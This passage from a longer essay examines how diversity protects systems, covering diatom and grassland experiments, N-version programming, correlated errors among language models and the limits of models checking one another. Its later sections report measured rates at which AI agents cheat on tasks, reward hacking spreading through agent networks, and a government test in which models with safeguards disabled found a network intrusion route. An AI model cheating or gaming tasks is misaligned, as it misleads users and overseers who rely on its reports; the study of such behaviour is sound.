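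Adding species can even make a community more vulnerable. Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, grew five species of North Sea diatoms, which are single-celled algae, alone and in mixtures of two, four and five. They exposed the cultures to gradual warming, daily temperature swings or both. They predicted each mixture's stability from how its species responded alone, then compared the prediction with the measured stability. Mixtures were on the whole more stable than predicted, and the difference was largest for pairs. Under gradual warming, however, the richer mixtures were less stable than predicted, which means that living together had made those species more vulnerable. The team's simulations suggest that strong competition between species with different preferred temperatures can either amplify or dampen the damage,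 depending on which species are present.

The number of systems is a poor guide to how well protected they are. Two systems that respond to a shock in opposite ways can be steadier together than ten that respond alike, and how systems affect one another can matter more than either their number or the differences in their responses.

### Lost members and lost yield

A system's average can stay steady even as it loses many of its members. Pitzer and colleagues took 39 squares of turf from grasslands in three regions of Germany, cut each into quarters and moved them to a common garden, where they mowed the quarters once or twice a year, with or without fertiliser. They had already estimated how 96 plant species respond to land-use intensity, so they knew how much response diversity each piece contained. Two years later, the pieces with more response diversity had changed less in greenness, a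 measure of how well the vegetation was functioning. They had also tended to lose species without gaining new ones, whereas in pieces with little response diversity, new species tended to replace those that disappeared.

When conditions change permanently, diversity insures the grassland's productivity because species that suit the new conditions take over from those that don't, which disappear. Pitzer and colleagues also found that more intensive land use reduced response diversity, because it favoured only the winning species. A community that has come through one such change may therefore have less protection against the next, especially if the next one goes in the opposite direction, and measuring greenness alone would not reveal this.

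Whether the losses matter depends on who is meant to benefit from the robustness. A fleet that can fish all of Bristol Bay benefits from a steady total, but a village that depends on one river does not, unless others share their catch. Similarly, if a diverse civilisation is made up of separate societies, a stable average does little for the people in the societies that disappear.

Diversity can also reduce average output. The formula describes only the variance, and the mean of a mixture is the average of its members' means unless they affect one another. Suppose the best of ten crop varieties yields 10 tonnes on average and the other nine yield 9, all with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.3. Planting equal areas of all ten gives a mean of 9.1 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1.8. In a year two standard deviations below the mean, the mixture yields about 5.5 tonnes and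 the best variety alone yields 4. The grower who plants the mixture therefore gives up almost a tonne in an average year for about an extra tonne and a half in a terrible one, which is worthwhile if a 4-tonne harvest would mean ruin but not if it would only mean a lower income.

A report that diversity increases productivity doesn't settle this question if it compares mixtures with the average species rather than the best one. Sasaki and colleagues, for example, compare a mixture with the average yield of its species grown alone, weighted by how much of each the experimenters planted. If one species yields 10 tonnes alone and another 4, an equal mixture that yields 8 tonnes beats the average of 7 but falls 2 tonnes short of the better species. *Combining field experiments and predictive models* points out that competition may also reduce the share of the highest-yielding species in a mixture.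 At Cedar Creek, however, Tilman, Reich and colleagues found that many of the more diverse plots outperformed even the best single species, as they report in *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment*.

In *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010) examined nine sockeye populations in Bristol Bay whose fish varied in how long they spent in fresh water and at sea. The more varied populations grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. A manager judged on the next few seasons would therefore have a reason to prefer uniform fish, much as Deutsche Bahn's managers had a reason to cut reserves. Schindler advises protecting weak populations from overfishing because they may be the strong ones later.

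### From grass to institutions

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *5. Diversity is essential for resilience to thrive* extends the case for diversity from species to institutions, cultures and systems of knowledge. The arithmetic applies to anything whose outputs add up, but the outputs of institutions often don't. A well-run tax office can't make up for a failed court the way one grass can make up for the loss of another as cattle feed. Several hospitals in one city can take each other's patients if they have spare beds, so planners can use the formula to help estimate how many beds they need. The formula is much less useful for a set of institutions that each do something the others can't.

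The experiments also leave open who should choose the mixture, since the ecologists chose it at Cedar Creek. The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it requires an estimate of r, and a correlation measured in ordinary years may not hold in a crisis. Ajowele and colleagues had only six extreme droughts in four decades of prairie records, even counting each site separately. Shocks that could bring down a country's institutions are rarer and less alike.

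## When systems built separately still fail together

The variance formula shows how much low correlation helps, but not how to achieve it. Having different people build the systems without consulting one another often doesn't prevent common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together from a shared cause. That cause may be a power supply or a faulty part, but it may also be a hard problem that separate builders get wrong in the same way.

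Some of the clearest evidence comes from software, because researchers can run many programs on the same million inputs. Copying a program gives no protection against its bugs, since every copy contains them. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, separate teams write several versions from one specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together once in a million.

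### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at two American universities. Working separately, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

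The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The number of shared failures was about a hundred standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

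About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers tested for only one of these. The students' shared teaching doesn't explain the pattern, because the common faults in the preliminary analysis all turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

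Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper was careful about its scope. It covered one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Voting could still improve reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

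### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors work in complete isolation. Let q(x) be the chance that a version picked at random fails on input x. For two versions picked independently, the chance that both fail on that input is q(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

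P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

If the systems failed independently, the rate of joint failure would equal the first term alone, the square of the average failure rate. The second term, the variance of q, makes joint failures more frequent unless every input is equally difficult, in which case it is zero.

Suppose that q is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Both versions then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or on one input in 10,000. Each version's average failure rate is 0.001, so if failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million, a hundredth as often. Joint failures are more common because the first version fails only on difficult inputs, where the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing, compared with its average of 0.1 per cent.

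Extra versions therefore help less than one would expect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote needs 17 versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. Extra versions can even make failures more frequent if most versions fail on some inputs. Suppose each version has a 60% chance of failing on each of the most difficult inputs, which make up one in a thousand, and never fails on the rest. A single version then fails on an average of 600 inputs in a million, but the majority of a very large panel fails on nearly all 1,000 of the difficult ones.

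Machines can fail together for much the same reason. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which would be enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. Engineers often allow for this by estimating the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables the others. Estimates from the available data range from 0.07 to 0.4. This makes a large difference for a system that needs two of its three components and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in a thousand demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit is about five.

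### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programmers, who find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption and let versions come from different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If methods A and B have failure chances q_A(x) and q_B(x), then

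P(both fail) = E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A]E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions fail together less often than independence predicts if the inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other.

In the earlier example, suppose A and B each fail with probability 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs, but not necessarily the same 1 per cent. How often they fail together then depends on how much those two sets of inputs overlap.

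| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

Neither version has become more reliable on its own, yet joint failures fall from 100 in a million to none.

Engineers rarely know how much the failures of two methods overlap. Littlewood and colleagues see no justification for assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment. If one method is much worse than the other, two versions built by the better method may fail together less often than one version from each. Even if the methods are equally good, mixing them is certain to help only where one working version is enough. Littlewood and colleagues point out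 that mixing methods can make a system worse when it relies on a majority vote among three versions.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus put diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to one another. The pluralist argument contains the same tension, because it depends on systems supporting one another and also failing separately.

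### The same wrong answers from different models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents, language models that can write and test software by themselves. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 opening tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

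Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or the agent system gave little protection against shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

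Voting still helped, as it had in 1986. Groups of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, which suggests that voting removed mistakes made by only one program but not the mistake that several programs shared.

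Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the match rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

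Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models having the same developer or similar sizes. They report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Some of this agreement may be harmless. Better models stop making careless mistakes, so their remaining errors fall on the hardest questions and on those where the answer key is wrong. But the results would look the same if models were also coming to reason alike.

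Adding a different kind of system will help if the shared difficulty is specific to language models, but it won't help much if everyone finds the same questions difficult. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers evidence on this from nine models of seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it, and 100 people had judged each pair. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so by the variance formula they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figure for people was 5.8.

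Kohli also simulated judges who voted independently but found the same pairs difficult, with difficulty measured by how much the people disagreed. The real panel was right 22 percentage points less often than independent voting would have been, and shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of this gap. Most of the shared error therefore seems to come from something the models have in common with each other but not with people.

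Other comparisons have also found similarities between separately built models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough. Models also resemble one another on tasks with no correct answer. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, who found an "artificial hivemind" effect, in which models from different families gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

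### Votes and joint failures

Majority votes among such models add little accuracy. Kohli's panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one was right.

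Even the correlations between pairs of systems don't determine how often all the systems fail together. Suppose that three systems each fail half the time and that any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. If all three are independent, they all fail together one time in eight. But the same figures hold if there are four equally likely outcomes, in which only the first system fails, only the second, only the third, or all three. Then all three fail together one time in four. The figures also hold if the four equally likely outcomes are that no system fails or that one of the three possible pairs fails, in which case all three never fail together.

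Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure in 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between 3 and 8 per cent, and a problem with a faulty answer key would also count as a shared failure. Even so, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems.

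### When models check one another

Shared errors are especially dangerous when one model is used to check another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that model judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

Several techniques for keeping AI systems safe share this weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists debate between models, training strong models under weaker supervisors, and using models to supply reward signals. All of them need the checker to remain informative when the model it checks is wrong. Using several such techniques at once may therefore add less protection than it appears to. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous outputs. If they fail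 independently, all three miss one output in a thousand. But if the misses all fall on the most difficult fifth of outputs, where each safeguard independently misses half, all three miss 0.2 × 0.5³, or 25 in a thousand.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a checker from another family of models helps. They gave true and false claims to 15 models from five families and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, this happens with probability

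p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Simple classifiers called probes extracted the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, the same reduction in correlation lowers the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the old correlation but cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than a more different one, at least when the models differ only in family.

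Probes did better than the models' written answers, with joint acceptance of 9.1 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

### Differences that count

Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two systems will fail differently. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of questions, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement was still there between systems from different companies. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and related models among the things their programs may have had in common, much as the maize hybrids of 1970 shared their cytoplasm.

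The differences worth paying for are those that change which inputs are difficult:

- **Data.** Models that learned from different material are less likely to have picked up the same misconception.
- **Methods.** Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. Similarly, a checker that runs a piece of code can catch mistakes that a second model reading it would miss.
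- **Suppliers.** A second supplier guards against one company's outage or faulty update, even if its model makes much the same errors of reasoning.
- **Objectives.** All versions written from one specification inherit its mistakes, however differently their authors work.

None of these guarantees independence. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even systems with different instruments can contain common design faults, so somebody has to measure how often they fail together. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require the right answers. If two models each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. The test misses errors that both models make consistently, such as accepting only that 61 is larger.

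Measurement is hardest for the rare disasters that matter most to the pluralist argument. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in a thousand demands. For once in a million, it must handle about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Knight and Leveson recommend following hardware designers, who look for causes that could disable several components at once and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance.

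## When one survivor is enough, and when one failure is enough

Systems that fail independently protect one another only if each failure stays within the system where it began. Pluralists assume this when they rely on the surviving systems to carry on. If a single failure can destroy every system, independence makes disaster more likely, because each system adds another way for disaster to start.

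### From one survivor to no failures

Suppose n systems each fail independently with probability p. If one survivor is enough to prevent disaster, disaster happens only when all n fail, which has probability pⁿ. Five independent systems that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in 100,000. If the five share a cause of failure and always fail together, disaster happens one time in ten.

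If one failure is enough to ruin everyone, all n systems have to hold. When each fails independently with probability p, the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hundred systems that each fail one time in a hundred, this is 63 per cent. If those systems always succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 per cent, the same as for a single system.

Many arrangements fall between these extremes. A city might get by with three of its five hospitals but not with two. If at least k of the n systems must survive, the chance of disaster is the sum of

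C(n, j)(1 − p)^j p^(n−j)

over every j from 0 to k − 1, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j survivors from n systems. The table applies this to five systems that each fail one time in ten.

| Survivors needed | Disaster if the five fail independently | Disaster if the five fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.046% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 10% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |

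Independence helps in every row except the last, though it hardly matters when four must survive. With more systems, the result depends more sharply on how many must survive. If a hundred independent systems each fail one time in ten, the chance that fewer than 80 survive is below 0.1 per cent, but the chance that fewer than 95 survive is 94 per cent. Adding independent systems therefore makes disaster very unlikely if the share that must survive is below the average survival rate, and almost certain if it is above.

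According to the Moore–Shannon theorem, a related result in engineering, enough unreliable components in the right structure make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in human organizations*, objects that complete reliability requires infinitely many components, and so an infinite cost.

### Where real dangers fall

A crop disease is close to the case where one survivor is enough. When disease struck maize in 1970, fields of unrelated maize would still have produced a crop. When one country's government collapses, the situation is often similar, because its neighbours' courts and farms keep working.

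With an engineered pathogen, by contrast, one failure can be enough. If a hundred laboratories each set their own safety rules, any of them could release a pathogen, and one that escapes from the most careless laboratory also infects people who live next to the most careful one. The same would be true of a hostile superintelligence if it could overpower every other system, because the good behaviour of the others would not protect anyone.

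Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use but differ in how much damage a single use can do. One produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape destruction. The other produces a biological agent that can kill billions from one release, and Bostrom expects civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

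### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

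- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks no one can reasonably be confident that it is false.

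The third feature is awkward for pluralists because it makes diversity of goals a source of danger. Persuading dangerous people to change their minds would not help much. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each had one chance in a thousand of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 99.97 per cent. Halving their number would reduce it only to 98 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be, Bostrom suggests that halving the group might cut the overall risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

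Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls requires surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. If monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Some dangers in Bostrom's scheme call for global governance but not for close surveillance. If emissions devastate civilisation only when a large share of the population pollutes, it doesn't matter if a few polluters escape punishment, but something must still compel reluctant states to do their part. Even a world authority would not prevent other dangers, such as a technology with a hidden flaw that perfectly coordinated decision-makers would judge safe and go ahead with.

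### Mistakes made with good intentions

A group can cause a disaster that none of its members wants. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all care about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

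Suppose that publishing a dangerous research result would do one unit of harm. Five laboratories each estimate its value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also one unit. Any one laboratory wrongly decides to publish 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five does so 58 per cent of the time. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, which follows the same logic. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Schubert's (2022) examples are the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that a single country might decide to geoengineer the climate.

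Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage members of a group from acting alone in this way. A group could follow it by voting, deliberating before anyone acts, or adopting a norm of deferring to the other members. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* opposes this use of the argument, and the same arithmetic can also favour acting alone. If publication would do one unit of good instead of harm, each laboratory would wrongly hold back 16 per cent of the time, but all five would do so only one time in 10,000. A rule that everyone must agree would block most of these good publications, since all five laboratories would approve only 42 per cent of the time.

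In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. They compared hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project, with polyarchies, in which any one of several decision-makers can approve it. Suppose that each evaluator independently accepts 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones.

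| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 80% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 4% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 36% |

The polyarchy accepts 32 percentage points more of both the good projects and the bad ones than the hierarchy does. If half of all projects are good, the polyarchy does better whenever a good project gains more than a bad one loses. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. That is reasonable for ordinary business ventures, where a failure costs investors their money.

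It is much less reasonable for a project that could start a pandemic. If a bad project does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good, a hierarchy needs five levels before its approvals do more good than harm on average, and with five levels it accepts only a third of the good projects. Committees can use intermediate rules, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out how much agreement a committee should require.

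Diversity is useful even in the strictest hierarchy, where every level can veto a project. One evaluator who recognises a bad project is enough to stop it, but five evaluators who make the same mistakes give no more protection than one.

### The worst member

So far every system has had the same chance of failing. If instead system i fails with probability pᵢ, and one failure is enough to cause ruin, the chance of ruin is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). It can never be lower than the worst system's chance of failing, however good the others are.

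AI models differ greatly in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks when working as agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of this, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. A Chinese news report on the results, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

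Suppose that Astra, Fable and Flash each carry out one task and cheat independently at these rates. All three cheat together about one time in 4,900, so a user who needs only one honest result is very well protected. But at least one of them cheats 65 per cent of the time. Making Astra completely honest would lower that figure by less than half a percentage point, whereas replacing Flash with another model as honest as Fable would lower it to 9 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the same scenarios may tempt several models at once, and cheating in a test is far from a catastrophe.

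A bad member can also make the others worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in networks of 256 AI agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

Using only the best model doesn't remove the problem. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred independent runs. The UK's AI Security Institute hasn't found a model that never cheats. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the institute's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. If one bad action is enough for disaster, a single system that acts many times is exposed in much the same way as many systems that each act once.

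### Containing a failure

Pluralists can reply that one failure ruins everyone only if nothing stops it from spreading. Let c be the chance that containment fails after a system has failed. If containment works independently each time, the chance of ruin becomes 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ. For a hundred systems that each fail one time in a hundred, it changes as follows:

| Failures that containment stops | Chance of ruin |
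|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

If containment stopped every failure from spreading, one survivor would again be enough. How close a society can come to this depends on the balance of offence and defence, which is how hard it is to protect against an attack compared with carrying one out. For example, a pathogen is harder to defend against if it spreads before anyone has symptoms, but a vaccine that people can make and distribute within days would make defence easier.

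Bostrom accepts part of this reply. His principle of differential technological development is to speed up protective technologies, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks, and slow down dangerous ones. He also proposes reducing the number of possible failures by having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that fewer people would own machines that make it. But he doubts that protection will always be available, because some technologies may continue to favour destruction however much defences improve.

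*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) shows how strong offence can be in computing. The UK institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose design had passed a security review and which contained no deliberately planted way in. It wanted to see whether the models could find and exploit a route by themselves, and both did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test measured their capability rather than how they would respond to the public. It also didn't measure defence. A company could use the same models to find and close routes first, but an attacker would need only one that the company had missed.

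### One authority, one point of failure

The other reply is that the remedy, a central authority, could ruin everyone if it failed, even though it can reduce the number of separate chances for disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, he writes, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

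Centralisation may also make the quality of leadership more erratic. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modelled how managers appoint other managers and found that managerial quality varies more over time when fewer people make the appointments. Concentrating authority increases both the good a highly capable leader can do and the damage a poor one can do. An authority with a 1 per cent chance of disastrous failure each year, independent from year to year, has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century.

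That is still far better than a hundred systems with the same annual failure rate and no containment, which have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a single year. If containment stops 99 failures in 100, the hundred systems together are as safe as the authority, and if it stops 999 in 1,000, they carry a tenth of the risk. The case for a single authority is therefore strongest against dangers that nobody can contain, provided the authority itself is unlikely to fail.

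Such an authority could be narrow. Under Bostrom's argument, it would need the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes and to settle conflicts that could devastate civilisation, but states wouldn't have to cooperate on anything else. Many separate bodies could still run farming, courts and most research. The arrangement still wouldn't be strictly pluralistic, because one agency could overrule all the others on the most dangerous questions.

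## How mutual support also spreads failure

Failures are harder to contain when systems depend on one another, but the third premise of the pluralist argument requires some dependence. Surviving systems can restore a damaged one only if they are connected to it, for example through trade, credit or shared work, and the same connection can spread the damage to them.

### Rescue and recolonisation

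Ecologists distinguish two ways in which one population can save another. In a rescue effect, immigrants add to a shrinking population before it dies out, while in recolonisation they start a new population where the old one has already gone. Sending grain to a hungry neighbouring country is an attempt at rescue, and sending engineers and judges after a country has collapsed is an attempt at something like recolonisation.

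The simplest model of recolonisation goes back to the ecologist Richard Levins. A species lives in many separate patches of habitat. Each local population dies out at a rate e, and each occupied patch sends out colonists who would settle new patches at a rate c if all the others were empty. The share of patches that are occupied, p, then changes at the rate

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep.

Suppose the local extinction rate, e, is 0.1 a year. Without colonists, a species that starts in every patch will occupy fewer than 1 per cent of them after 50 years. If the colonisation rate, c, is 0.4 a year, the share of occupied patches settles at 1 − e/c, or 75 per cent, and stays there even though every population eventually dies out. If a catastrophe then empties nine tenths of the occupied patches, the species recovers to 90 per cent of its former range in only about 15 years.

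Epidemiologists use the same equation for disease, with p as the share of populations infected, c as the rate at which the infection spreads and e as the rate at which populations clear it. If a parasite travels as easily as the colonists and each population takes ten years on average to clear it, the share infected will settle at three quarters. Links that are good enough for recolonisation can also spread an epidemic, unless somebody inspects what crosses them.

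### May's criterion

Links can make a system less stable even when nothing harmful passes through them. In 1972 Robert May showed that ecological communities assembled at random tend to become less stable as they gain species and links, contrary to what most ecologists had believed.

May's model has S species, each of which would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 if it lived alone. Each species affects any other with probability C, the connectance. The strengths of these effects are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. When S is large, the community almost certainly returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if

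s√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly does not if s√(SC) is above 1. Roughly speaking, each species feels the effects of about SC others. Some of these effects are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel out, and their typical total grows only with the square root of SC. Once that total outweighs each species' tendency to correct itself, small disturbances grow.

With a connectance of 0.5 and a strength of 0.25, s√(SC) is 0.88 for 25 species, which is stable, and 1.77 for 100 species, which is unstable. The limit at these values is 32 species. A community of 100 could be stable only if the connectance fell below 0.16 or the strength below about 0.14.

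The criterion concerns stability, and Holling's budworm forest shows that a system can persist for a long time without being stable. Real communities also aren't random. The criterion therefore doesn't show that large, diverse systems must collapse, but it does suggest that a growing system needs weaker links, fewer links per member or some special structure to stay stable.

### Mutualists and predators

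May's random links include every kind of relationship. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out what happens when all the links are of one kind. They also ran simulations to find the largest community with at least an even chance of being stable. These are their results for a connectance of 0.25 and a strength of 0.2:

| Links between species | Largest community |
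|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 482 |
| Random | 72 |
| Competition | 33 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 28 |
| Mutualism | 23 |
| Nested mutualism | 20 |

For the connectance and strength in the earlier example, their formulas give a limit of about 242 species for predators and prey, 32 for random links and 11 for mutualists.

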